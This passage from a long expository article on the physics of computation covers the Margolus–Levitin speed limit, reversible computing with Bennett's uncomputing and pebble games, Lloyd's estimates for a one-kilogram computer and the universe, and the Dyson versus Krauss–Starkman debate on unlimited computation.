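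2. Let a time t pass. Each coefficient cₙ becomes cₙe^(−iEₙt/ħ). It keeps its size but turns like the hand of a clock, making Eₙ/h turns per second. The state changes because hands with different energies turn at different speeds.

3. Form the overlap between the initial state and the later one, S(t) = Σ |cₙ|²e^(−iEₙt/ħ). It equals 1 at the start and 0 when the two states are orthogonal. Its real part is Σ |cₙ|² cos(Eₙt/ħ), and its imaginary part is −Σ |cₙ|² sin(Eₙt/ħ).

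4. Apply the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x ≥ 0. The two sides are equal at x = 0 and x = π, and the left side is larger everywhere else. Setting x = Eₙt/ħ in each term of the real part and adding up the terms gives Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

5. At the moment when the states become orthogonal, S = 0, so its real and imaginary parts are both zero. The inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and therefore t ≥ h/4E.

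The average energy enters in step 4, where the terms in x add up to Et/ħ. The spread ΔE does not appear in the proof. Energy is measured from the lowest level because the inequality fails for some negative values of x.

A simple system attains the bound. Suppose it starts in the state (|0⟩ + |2E⟩)/√2, an equal superposition of energies 0 and 2E, so its average energy is E. The coefficient of the upper level makes 2E/h turns per second, so after h/4E seconds it has made half a turn and changed sign. The system is then in the state (|0⟩ − |2E⟩)/√2, which is orthogonal to the first. After another h/4E seconds it returns to its initial state, and it continues to alternate between the two as long as it stays isolated.

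A system with an average energy of kT at 300 kelvin needs at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for each change, so it can make at most 25 trillion changes per second.

### Why two figures circulate

The alternating system passes between its two states at a rate of 4E/h, or about 6 × 10³³ times per second per joule of its energy. Margolus and Levitin's summary gives a lower figure of 3 × 10³³ operations per second per joule, which corresponds to 2E/h. This figure applies to a system that passes through a long sequence of mutually orthogonal states.

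The difference comes from the energy levels that a long sequence requires. A system needs at least N energy levels to have N mutually orthogonal states. If it cycles through the N states at a steady pace, the lowest-energy way to do so uses N equally spaced and equally probable levels, starting from zero. The average energy is then half the highest, as it is for the system with two levels. But the coefficient of the highest level, which makes half a turn per step with two states, makes (N − 1)/N of a turn with N states. This is nearly a full turn when N is large, so the same average energy produces only about half as many steps per second.

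In *Energy as Rate of Computing* (2004), the engineer Michael Frank combines the two figures in one formula, which gives a maximum rate of 2EN/[h(N − 1)] for a cycle of N states. This equals 4E/h for two states, 3E/h for three and about 2.2E/h for ten, and it approaches 2E/h as N increases.

Margolus and Levitin showed that an ordinary large object, whose energy levels are irregular and closely packed rather than equally spaced, can in principle also run at 2E/h. Its state has to give equal probability to equal intervals of energy, up to a maximum of 2E. Successive states are then very nearly orthogonal, and the remaining overlap approaches zero as the number of levels grows.

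They illustrated the rate with a simplified gas of identical particles that hop between the sites of a grid. If each particle has energy δE, a total energy E provides E/δE particles. Each hop empties one site and fills another, so at most 2E/δE sites change in each time step δT. Assuming that δE δT is at least h, the sites change at a rate of at most 2E/h. Because this argument relies on an assumption like Bremermann's, it is not a second proof of the limit.

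The next table compares the rates, including Bremermann's. Its last column sets E equal to mc², as Bremermann did and as the physicist Seth Lloyd later did for a hypothetical one-kilogram computer.

| Limit | Event counted | Maximum rate | Per second per joule held | Per second per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann | Bits sent through internal channels | E/h | 1.5 × 10³³ | 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ |
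| Margolus–Levitin, long sequence | Changes to a new orthogonal state | 2E/h | 3.0 × 10³³ | 2.71 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Margolus–Levitin, two states | Changes between the same two states | 4E/h | 6.0 × 10³³ | 5.43 × 10⁵⁰ |

Bremermann's figure is the lowest, but it is not necessarily the strictest limit, because he counted a different event and his argument was too rough to distinguish limits that differ by a factor of two or four.

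The column for a kilogram also overstates what an ordinary machine could do. Margolus and Levitin note that if a system cannot reach energies below some level, the calculation should measure its energy from that level. The atoms in a chip do not turn into radiation while it runs, so most of its mc² should not count. The energy of the chip's motion as a whole should not count either. A computer on a moving train passes through a series of distinct positions relative to the track, but these do not help it compute. Margolus and Levitin therefore count only the changes that occur in the system's own rest frame.

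The limit on a machine's total rate of operations is the same however its energy is divided among processors. A single processor holding one joule can change state at most 3 × 10³³ times per second. If that joule is split equally among a thousand processors, each can change state at most 3 × 10³⁰ times per second, so their combined limit is still 3 × 10³³.

One change of state could involve many gates acting at once, so it is not equivalent to one logic operation. In 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan also challenged the assumption that every computational step requires a change to an orthogonal state.

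### Which systems can reach the limit

A system needs at least h/4E and at least h/4ΔE to reach an orthogonal state, so the larger of these times is the limit. Some physicists had assumed without proof that a system could always reach this limit. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that only one kind of state reaches it exactly, the equal combination of two energy levels described above, for which ΔE = E. For any other ratio of ΔE to E, no state reaches the limit, but some come arbitrarily close. A formula that gave a higher minimum time would therefore need information about the system beyond E and ΔE.

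Their construction for a large spread starts from the two-level state and moves a tiny part of the probability from the upper level to a much higher one, whose energy is an odd multiple of the upper level's. When the upper level's coefficient has made half a turn, the higher level's coefficient has made an odd number of half turns. Both have changed sign, so the system reaches an orthogonal state at the same moment as before. If the higher level has enough energy and a low enough probability, it adds almost nothing to the average energy E but much more to the spread ΔE. The time is then just above h/4E, even though ΔE is much larger than E.

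A system at any temperature above absolute zero is in a mixed state, meaning it has some probability of being in each of many quantum states. Levitin and Toffoli showed that no mixed state reaches an orthogonal state in the minimum time. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) also considers partial changes, in which the final state still overlaps with the initial one. It identifies every system that attains the Margolus–Levitin limit for full or partial changes, and excludes all those with some probability of being in every possible state, including any object in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero.

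A third bound applies to systems that have a highest energy as well as a lowest one, which includes most devices for storing quantum information. Ness, Alberti and Sagi (2022), in *Quantum Speed Limit for States with a Bounded Energy Spectrum*, proved that such a system also needs at least

t ≥ h/4(E_max − E),

where E_max is the highest energy and the lowest is again zero. The proof repeats the Margolus–Levitin argument with each energy Eₙ replaced by its distance from the top, E_max − Eₙ. Running time backwards turns the ladder of energy levels upside down in just this way, and a system takes as long to go from one state to another as to come back. For this reason the authors call it the dual bound.

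Adding energy to such a system raises its maximum speed only until the average energy reaches half of E_max, where both bounds give a minimum time of h/(2E_max). At nine tenths of E_max, the Margolus–Levitin bound would allow a change in about 0.28 h/E_max, but the dual bound requires at least 2.5 h/E_max, nine times as long. A system that is certain to be in its highest level has the maximum energy but never reaches an orthogonal state.

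Experiments can test these limits by measuring the overlap S(t) as it falls. Ness and colleagues describe a test of the two older bounds, published in 2021, that used a single atom in a lattice of laser light. The experimenters put the atom into a combination of two conditions, one in which a sudden change set it in motion and one in which it stayed in its initial state as a reference. They used the interference between the two to measure how much the moving atom still overlapped with its starting state. When the spread in energy exceeds the average, the Mandelstam–Tamm bound restricts the early part of the atom's evolution and the Margolus–Levitin bound restricts the later part.

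### Energy held, not energy spent

In the figure of 3 × 10³³ operations per second per joule, the joule is energy the system has rather than energy it consumes, so the figure is not an efficiency rating. The proof describes an isolated system, whose average energy stays the same. The two-level system that attains the bound still has all its energy after a trillion changes of state, and that energy allows the next trillion.

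A system that holds one joule for a year could pass through about 10⁴¹ distinct states without drawing any more energy, whereas a joule dissipated as heat to erase bits cannot be reused to erase more.

The limit applies to energy multiplied by time, which physicists call action and measure in joule-seconds, the units of Planck's constant, h. In Frank's account, flipping one isolated bit takes at least h/4 of action. A system with twice the energy supplies that amount in half the time. A system with very little energy can also supply it, given enough time, so the bound does not set a minimum energy for an operation.

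A working chip is not isolated, since it takes in power and gives off heat. Physicists have extended the bound to systems driven from outside, but one can also count the power supply as part of the system, as Bremermann did when he included it in the machine's mass. The larger system contains more energy, so its maximum rate is higher.

Bremermann treated heat separately. He adopted Brillouin's view that every observation dissipates energy, at least kT ln 2 if the signal's frequency ν is low and at least hν if hν is above kT. At room temperature, hν exceeds kT above roughly 6 × 10¹² cycles per second, thousands of times faster than the computers of 1962. A designer who wanted to process many bits with little heat would therefore use many slow channels instead of a few fast ones. But this estimate depends on Brillouin's view, which Bennett later rejected.

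## 1973–2000: computing without erasing

The Landauer bound applies only to steps that lose information, so a computer that never lost any would have no minimum heat output. Landauer considered building one by saving everything that an ordinary computer would discard. He objected that this would only postpone the heat, because the machine would have to erase the saved bits before reusing the memory.

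In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Bennett showed how a machine can clear the saved bits without erasing them. Yves Lecerf had described reversible machines ten years earlier, but Lecerf's paper attracted little notice, according to Vitányi's *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (2005).

### Compute, copy, retrace

Bennett worked with Turing machines, model computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a fixed list of rules. An ordinary Turing machine can reach the same state from several earlier ones. Bennett's version has a second tape, on which it records which rule it applies at each step. The latest entry and the present state together determine the previous state, so every step is reversible.

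A computation then has three stages:

1. Compute the answer while recording the history.
2. Copy the answer onto a third tape, which is blank at the start.
3. Run the first stage backwards. Undoing each step also removes its entry from the history.

At the end, the history tape is blank again, the first tape holds the original input and the third holds the answer. The machine must copy the answer before it retraces its steps, because retracing turns the answer on the first tape back into the input. Copying the answer onto a blank tape loses no information, just as a controlled-NOT loses none when it copies a bit onto a blank one. Computer scientists now call the backward run uncomputing.

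Bennett answers Landauer's objection by arguing that the history, unlike random data, follows entirely from the input and the rules, which the machine still has. He notes that R. W. Keyes of IBM came close to the idea in 1970. Keyes remarked that a saved history might let a computer reverse its steps, but thought this impractical in a general-purpose machine.

The machine keeps its input because several inputs may lead to the same answer. If it added 1 and 3 and kept only the 4, it could not run backwards, since 2 + 2 also makes 4. Bennett showed that the machine can clear the input too when the answer determines it. The machine runs a second program that computes a copy of the input from the answer, cancels the original input against this copy, and runs the second program backwards. This is practical only if the second program is fast. For example, the product of two primes determines the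 primes, but nobody knows a fast way to find them on a conventional computer.

### A circuit with two gates

Uncomputing works the same way in a circuit of gates, provided that some reversible gate can do AND. Landauer had noticed that a three-bit gate can do this, although no combination of reversible gates on one or two bits can. The Toffoli gate, named after Tommaso Toffoli, then at MIT, passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third, the target, if both of them are 1. Its only effect is to exchange the patterns 110 and 111, so applying it twice restores the original bits.

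If the target bit starts at 0, a Toffoli gate sets it to the AND of the other two bits. If the other two bits are both 1, the gate acts as a NOT on the target. Toffoli gates can therefore compute any function of bits, given enough extra bits with known values.

Suppose a circuit must check whether three bits, a, b and c, are all 1. One gate combines a with b, and a second combines the result with c. The reversible version needs two blank scratch bits and a blank output bit. The table shows its steps when all three inputs are 1.

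| Step | a, b, c | Scratch 1 | Scratch 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toffoli gate on a and b, with scratch 1 as target | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toffoli gate on scratch 1 and c, with scratch 2 as target | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Controlled-NOT copies scratch 2 to the output | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat the second Toffoli gate | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat the first Toffoli gate | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

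The circuit has to undo the second gate before the first, because undoing the second requires the first gate's result. The same five operations work for all eight possible inputs and always leave both scratch bits at 0.

With random inputs, an ordinary circuit that kept only the answer would lose 2.46 bits and release at least 1.70 kT of heat. The reversible circuit has no minimum heat, but it takes five operations instead of two and still holds a, b and c at the end. A designer could save two operations by having the second Toffoli gate write directly to the output, so that only the first gate needs undoing.

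### Computing with colliding balls

Fredkin and Toffoli (1982), in *Conservative Logic*, described an idealised machine that computes without dissipating energy. A reversible gate on paper does not prove that a physical device could do this. They began with the Fredkin gate, a three-bit gate in which a control bit determines whether two data bits go straight through or swap places. If one of the data bits is 0, one output is the AND of the control bit and the other data bit. Unlike the Toffoli gate, the Fredkin gate never changes the number of 1s, so the machine can represent each 1 with a physical object that it neither creates nor destroys.

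In Fredkin and Toffoli's model, identical hard balls move at a constant speed along the lines of a grid. A ball at a given point and time represents 1, and the absence of a ball represents 0. Two paths meet at right angles. If only one ball arrives, it carries straight on. If two arrive together, they bounce off each other and leave along two other paths, which are empty in every other case. A ball on either of these paths means that both inputs were 1, so the collision computes an AND. Fixed mirrors steer the balls to the next meeting point and delay them where necessary so that they arrive on time. Fredkin and Toffoli built their gate from such collisions, and they could build any circuit from that gate.

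The balls and mirrors are perfectly elastic, so the machine computes at a finite speed without turning any of the balls' kinetic energy into heat. But replacing each gate of a conventional circuit with Fredkin gates produces unwanted outputs in proportion to the number of gates. Fredkin and Toffoli called these outputs garbage and removed them with the same three stages Bennett used, by joining a circuit to its mirror image and copying the answer at the midpoint.

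The model is vulnerable to noise because its balls lose no energy, and ordinary circuits rely on such losses to standardise signals. Fredkin and Toffoli asked whether the slightest disturbance would grow until it made the results meaningless, but did not answer the question. The model shows that the laws of mechanics permit computing without dissipation, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone could build such a machine.

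Bennett's 1973 paper proposed a machine that uses thermal motion instead of excluding it. His example was the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA. It moves along the DNA and adds one matching unit of RNA at a time, in a chemical reaction that can go either way. Without a driving force, such a computer would wander back and forth and take about T² steps to finish a T-step computation. A small driving force makes it drift forward, and it can dissipate much less than kT per step if it runs slowly.

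The same example shows how much energy irreversible erasure dissipates. If the by-products of copying were abundant enough, the enzyme would uncompute the RNA by running backwards and removing it, checking each unit against the DNA. Cells instead break RNA down with other enzymes that do not check. The reverse of this reaction could add any of the four kinds of unit at each position, so the cell needs a phosphate concentration four times higher to keep the breakdown going. By Bennett's calculation, this dissipates an extra kT ln 4 of energy per unit, which is the Landauer bound for erasing two random bits.

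### The price in memory and time

Reversible computing reduces heat but uses more memory and time. If an ordinary Turing machine takes T steps, Bennett's 1973 version takes about 4T. Retracing the computation doubles the number of steps, and Bennett doubled it again by making each write and the tape movement after it separate steps. This slowdown is modest, but recording the history takes about T squares of tape. A job that takes a million steps and uses only a thousand squares would need a million more for its history.

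Bennett shortened the history by dividing the job into segments. After each segment, the machine stores a checkpoint, which is a complete copy of its working memory, and then retraces the segment to clear the history tape for the next one. The tape only has to hold the history of one segment, but the checkpoints accumulate. At the end, the machine copies the answer and runs all the segments backwards to clear the checkpoints. It therefore performs every step of the job four times, twice forwards and twice backwards.

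Using more segments shortens the history but requires more checkpoints. For a computation of T steps with checkpoints of size S, the total extra memory is smallest when the history and the checkpoints take up equal space, and that minimum is 2√(TS). For the job with a million steps, this is about 63,000 squares instead of a million.

### Checkpoints as a pebble game

In 1989 Bennett went further and cleared checkpoints along the way too. He suggested picturing the problem as a game, which Li and Vitányi analysed in *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* (1996). The segments form a line of numbered places, and a pebble on place 5 means that the checkpoint at the end of segment 5 is in memory. The player may add or remove a pebble on a place only if the place just before it has one. The input, which the machine keeps throughout, counts as a permanent pebble on place 0.

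The rule reflects what the machine can do reversibly. To create checkpoint 5, it starts from checkpoint 4, computes one segment while recording a history, copies the result and retraces its steps. To remove checkpoint 5, it does the same, except that it cancels the stored checkpoint against the new result instead of copying. Each move therefore runs one segment forward and back.

To advance two places and leave a pebble only at the end, the player puts a pebble on 1, puts another on 2, and removes the first, which takes three moves. To advance four places, the player advances to 2 in the same way, then from 2 to 4, and then removes the pebble on 2. Each of these steps takes three moves, for a total of nine. Each doubling of the distance triples the number of moves and requires one more pebble. A job of 2ⁿ segments thus takes 3ⁿ runs and at most n + 1 stored checkpoints besides the input.

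For eight segments, this makes 27 runs. In the table, a plus sign means adding a checkpoint and a minus sign means removing one.

| Aim | Moves | Checkpoints left |
|---|---|---|
| Advance from 0 to 4 | +1 +2 −1 +3 +4 −3 +1 −2 −1 | 4 |
| Advance from 4 to 8 | +5 +6 −5 +7 +8 −7 +5 −6 −5 | 4 and 8 |
| Remove 4 | +1 +2 −1 +3 −4 −3 +1 −2 −1 | 8 |

The machine never stores more than four checkpoints at once. If the last one contains data besides the answer, the machine can copy the answer and play the whole game backwards, which doubles the work.

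A job of 1,024 segments takes ten doublings, and therefore 59,049 runs. This is about 58 times as many as the 1,024 runs of a single pass, but the machine stores only 11 checkpoints. Other versions of the scheme use more memory and less time. If each stretch has k equal parts instead of two, kⁿ segments take (2k − 1)ⁿ runs and n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. For 1,024 segments, the choices include these:

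| Parts per stretch | Levels | Runs | Runs per segment | Stored checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 59,049 | 58 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 16,807 | 16 | 16 |
| 32 | 2 | 3,969 | 3.9 | 63 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 2,047 | 2.0 | 1,024 |

Going from halves to quarters removes more than two thirds of the work and adds only five checkpoints.

A player with n pebbles can reach place 2ⁿ − 1, and Li and Vitányi proved that no strategy can get further. With two pebbles, for example, the player can get pebbles onto places 2 and 3. To reach 4, the player would have to free the pebble on 2, but that requires a pebble on 1, and both pebbles are already in use.

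### Limits of the trade-off

For a program that takes T steps and uses S units of memory, Robert Levine and Alan Sherman worked out the general cost of Bennett's scheme in 1990. For any positive number ε, the reversible version can run in a time proportional to

T × (T/S)^ε,

using memory proportional to

ε2^(1/ε) × S × (1 + log(T/S)).

The version that divides each stretch in half has ε of about 0.58. A smaller ε makes the slowdown grow more slowly as jobs get longer, but it also raises the factor ε2^(1/ε), from about 100 when ε is 0.1 to more than 50,000 when ε is 0.05. For a fixed ε, the memory grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

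The opposite extreme is to use as little memory as possible. In *Reversible space equals deterministic space*, Lange, McKenzie and Tapp (1997) showed that a reversible machine can do any computation with memory proportional to S, however long the computation takes. The memory states from which the original program would reach a given final state form a tree, with that final state at its root. The machine walks around this tree in a fixed order, like someone following a wall through a maze, until it reaches the root. Because the order is fixed, the machine's current position determines its previous one, so it doesn't need to keep a history.

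The tree can include almost every possible state of the memory, so the time grows exponentially with S. A memory of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ states. The method is useless for all but very small programs, but it disproved Li and Vitányi's conjecture that every reversible simulation must essentially follow the rules of the pebble game.

These results leave open whether some method could keep both time and memory close to the original. *Separations of reversible and irreversible space-time complexity classes* conjectures that no method can, and that a scheme of Bennett's gives the smallest possible product of time and memory. It proves that reversible machines need more time and memory, taken together, in a restricted setting where programs may consult a special external function, but the general case remained a conjecture.

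### Erasing a little to save time and memory

Li and Vitányi treated erased bits as a resource, like time or memory. In their version of the pebble game, the player may occasionally remove a pebble even when there is no pebble on the position before it. This corresponds to irreversibly erasing a checkpoint of S bits.

For a job of 1,024 segments, the machine could advance 64 segments at a time by Bennett's method, which takes 729 runs, and then erase the checkpoint it started from. After 16 advances, it has made 11,664 runs, erased 15 checkpoints, and never stored more than eight at once. The fully reversible method takes five times as many runs and stores up to 11 checkpoints. If the original program erases one bit per step, and each segment has as many steps as a checkpoint has bits, the program erases the equivalent of 1,024 checkpoints. The mixed method erases about 1.5% of that and does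 roughly 11 times the work of a single pass.

The machine can save more memory by storing fewer checkpoints, but each further checkpoint it does without roughly doubles the number of erasures. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* shows that the machine also has to make these erasures at precise moments in the simulation.

### What a reversible machine still has to erase

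Uncomputing clears the history but leaves the input and the answer. Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a user who throws away the input after every job. They argued that the user, rather than the computation, is then responsible for the heat, and that the number of bits lost is at most the length of the input. A computation with a 1,000-bit input and a trillion gates would erase at most 1,000 bits, whereas a conventional circuit might lose information at nearly every gate.

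Landauer's objection thus still holds for data that the machine cannot reconstruct. Vitányi points out that a machine with limited memory must eventually erase something to make room. Each new job overwrites an old input or discards an old answer, unless the machine can cancel it against another copy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also list resetting memory and erasing tapes among the losses that remain in reversible Turing machines.

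Li and Vitányi gave a formula for the smallest possible loss. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits. Let C(x|y) be the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is available. Replacing x with y in an otherwise reversible computation then requires a total of about

C(x|y) + C(y|x)

bits that the machine either erases or receives from outside. The erased part is C(x|y), the information about x that y does not contain.

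For example, a thousand different numbers can be arranged in 1000! orders, so a randomly shuffled list of them holds about 8,530 bits of information about its order. A machine that replaces the list with a sorted one must erase about that many bits, however many comparisons it makes. Encrypting a file requires almost no erasure if the machine keeps the key, because it can then recover the original file.

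The formula also implies that a machine should compress unwanted data before erasing it. The first million binary digits of π look random, but a short program can generate them. A machine could run that program, cancel the stored digits against the new ones and uncompute the rest, leaving only the program to erase. Finding the shortest description is generally extremely slow. Li and Vitányi's method tries every program shorter than the data, so its running time doubles with each additional bit. They proved that, for some strings, there is a long series of increasing time limits, each of which reduces the number of bits the machine has to erase.

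Information about errors caused by thermal noise has to be erased, because it cannot be computed from the input. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of each bit and corrects them by majority vote, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks. Each check then erases on average 0.034 bits of information about which copy, if any, had flipped, which releases at least 0.024 kT of heat. The total heat from these checks grows with the length of the computation, unlike the heat from discarding the input and answer. A trillion checks erase about 34 billion bits, even if the input and answer are only a few bits long.

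## 1999–2017: estimates of ultimate computing capacity, and an objection

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (preprint 1999, published 2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the Margolus–Levitin bound to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He calculated how fast this "ultimate laptop" could run and how much it could store if only the laws of physics limited it. By E = mc², its mass is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and he assumed that it could use all of that energy for computing.

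### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd divided the energy among the machine's logic gates and used the higher of the two Margolus–Levitin rates, 4E/h, which suits simple gates such as NOT and the Toffoli gate. The total is 4mc²/h, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. For operations that cycle through many states, he halved the rate.

Some existing devices run at this limit for the energy they use. In one kind of quantum computer, the spin of an atomic nucleus stores a bit, and a magnetic field turns the spin from up to down in a time of exactly h/4E, where E is the spin's average energy in the field. Such machines are slow because E is tiny. Nearly all their energy is in the mass of the nuclei and is not used for computing.

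The most memory a kilogram of matter in a litre can have, in bits, is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Calculating that entropy exactly would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, so Lloyd estimated it by supposing that all the mass had turned into light in thermal equilibrium. A litre of radiation with 9 × 10¹⁶ joules has a temperature of 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin. Its entropy is 4E/3T, or about 2 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, which is equivalent to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Other particles would add little, since even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the entropy only tenfold.

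The temperature describes the range of states available to the machine. While computing, the machine is in one definite state at each moment, so its actual entropy is zero. But to someone who did not know the program, it would look like a plasma at nearly a billion kelvin, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion.

With 10³¹ bits in use, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second. Light needs a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit flips more than eight billion times. Distant parts of the machine therefore have to work almost independently, and a program in which each step depends on the previous result could not use most of the machine's capacity.

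Lloyd also considered a kilogram that stays ordinary matter, with about 10²⁵ nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing, each bit could flip about 10¹⁵ times per second, giving 10⁴⁰ operations per second in total. That is 10¹⁰ times smaller than the first figure, but still 10³⁰ times his figure for a laptop of the time.

### The Bekenstein bound and the black-hole case

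The physicist Jacob Bekenstein had proposed a general limit on stored information in 1981. By the Bekenstein bound, a system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits. He argued that if an object could hold more entropy than this, dropping it into a black hole could lower the total entropy of the universe. For one kilogram, the bound is 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per metre of radius. A sphere with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the bound allows it about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's radiation holds nearly 10¹¹ times less.

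Shrinking the machine lowers the bound, because R falls while E stays the same. The smallest possible radius is that of a black hole, which for one kilogram is 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. The bound is then 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, which is exactly the black hole's entropy. The maximum remains 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second because the energy is unchanged, but these operations are spread over far fewer bits. Each bit flips in about 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds, and a signal travels halfway around the hole in less than a quarter of that time. Every bit can therefore influence every other within a single step, so the machine suits computations in which each step depends on the last.

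| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Bits | Flips per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Radiation filling a litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ |

A black hole this small would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. Anyone could read the answer only if the hole's radiation carries information about what went in. Lloyd left whether it does, and how to program a black hole, as questions for a future theory of quantum gravity.

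### The heat from correcting errors

Lloyd assumed reversible logic throughout, so 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second need not produce any heat. His estimate depends on this assumption, because if every operation erased one random bit in surroundings at 300 kelvin, the machine would turn its entire mass-energy into heat within 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

Errors still produce heat, because a machine cannot uncompute information about random faults. Lloyd assumed that the machine sheds this information as thermal radiation at the temperature of its memory. Radiation from the six faces of a ten-centimetre cube can carry off about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. The machine would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong.

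Even at that error rate, the machine would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts of power, slightly more than the Sun's output. Discarding each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, which at 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, two million times the value at room temperature. The machine would use the energy equivalent of its mass in about a fifth of a nanosecond. Cooler radiation would remove fewer bits per second, so the machine would have to make fewer errors. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

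The energy dissipated thus depends on how reliable the machine is, and no law of physics that Lloyd used fixes the error rate.

### The observable universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd extended the calculation to the observable universe. He found that all the matter in it could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang.

He assumed an age t of 10¹⁰ years, an average density ρ of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, and a visible region whose size is the distance light travels in that time. He ignored factors such as 2π and the expansion that has carried the edge of this region further out. The volume is about c³t³, and the energy is ρc² times the volume, or roughly 10⁶⁸ joules. Dividing the energy by ħ gives about 10¹⁰² operations per second. Multiplying this rate by the age, 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, gives a total near 10¹²⁰ operations.

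The general formula for the total number of operations is ρc⁵t⁴/ħ. Cosmologists believe that the density ρ is close to the critical value of about 1/Gt², where G is the gravitational constant, which makes the total proportional to t². The total grows because an older universe has had more time to compute and more matter has come into view.

To estimate the memory, Lloyd again assumed that all matter was converted into radiation. If the gravitational field could also store information, the number of bits would rise to about 10¹²⁰, but this figure was provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. By his generous estimate, a billion computers had performed no more than 10³¹ operations in the previous two years and stored 10²¹ bits.

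Lloyd interpreted the totals in three ways. They are an upper limit on what any computer made of all this matter could have done by now, and a lower limit on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. If the universe is regarded as a computer, they are also the size of the computation it performs, though Lloyd called this interpretation controversial.

### Dyson's argument for unlimited computation

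Lloyd's total covers only the past. If the universe lasts forever, a system with a fixed amount of energy has unlimited time to use it, so the Margolus–Levitin bound sets no limit on the total number of operations. The supply of energy to dissipate could still run out, but Freeman Dyson (1979) argued in *Time without end* that a finite supply could last forever.

He assumed that the universe keeps expanding and cooling, that the laws of physics do not change and that protons never decay. He was writing about living creatures, and assumed that life could move into whatever materials suited a colder environment. His argument is about rates and heat, so it applies equally to computers. The physicists Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), restated it in equations before disputing it.

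The argument starts from a scaling law in which halving a creature's temperature halves the speed of all its processes, so it experiences half as many moments per second. Each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy, about 10²³ bits for a person at 300 kelvin who dissipates 200 watts and has one moment of awareness per second. The energy needed to get rid of that entropy is proportional to temperature, as in the Landauer bound. Halving the temperature therefore halves both the energy per moment and the number of moments per second, so the power falls to a quarter.

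Radiating the heat away is harder. Dyson showed that the maximum power a body can radiate at low temperatures falls as the cube of the temperature. Halving the temperature reduces the heat the creature produces to a quarter, but reduces the maximum it can radiate to an eighth. With 10²³ bits per moment and a radiator containing 10²⁸ electrons, the creature could not radiate heat as fast as it produced it below about 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin.

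Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, waking only part of the time and still radiating stored heat while it sleeps. If the waking fraction shrinks in proportion to the temperature T, the average number of moments per second falls as T² and the average power as T³, which matches the rate at which the radiator can shed heat.

If the creature lowers its temperature over time as t⁻ᵖ, the total number of moments is proportional to the integral of t⁻²ᵖ, which grows without limit if p is at most 1/2. The total energy is proportional to the integral of t⁻³ᵖ, which stays finite if p is greater than 1/3. Any value between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore gives an unlimited number of moments for a finite amount of energy. With p at 0.4, for example, the number of moments so far roughly doubles each time the universe becomes 32 times older, while the energy still to be spent falls by half.

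### Krauss and Starkman's reply

By the time Krauss and Starkman wrote, astronomers had evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy density of empty space. In such a universe, every observer has a horizon, which they put at about 18 billion light years, beyond which nothing can ever reach the observer. The horizon also gives space a minimum temperature, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin by their formula.

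This is enough to defeat Dyson's scheme. At 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, one joule can erase only a finite number of random bits, about 5 × 10⁵². Refrigeration doesn't help, because the heat must still go into surroundings at the minimum temperature. The creature also can't live off the horizon's radiation, because cooling a body enough to absorb it takes more energy than the body gains.

Krauss and Starkman also argued that hibernation fails in any universe that expands forever:

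- The energy supply is finite. A collector can attract distant matter only by gravity, and in most models expansion eventually carries the matter away faster than gravity can gather it. Radiation arrives by itself, but it thins out so quickly that the total collected never exceeds some finite amount.
- A sleeper needs an alarm clock. A clock that obeys Dyson's scaling law has a minimum working temperature too, and any clock made of a finite number of particles eventually breaks.
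- Cooling stops working. Once kT is much smaller than the gaps between a body's energy levels, the body almost stops radiating.

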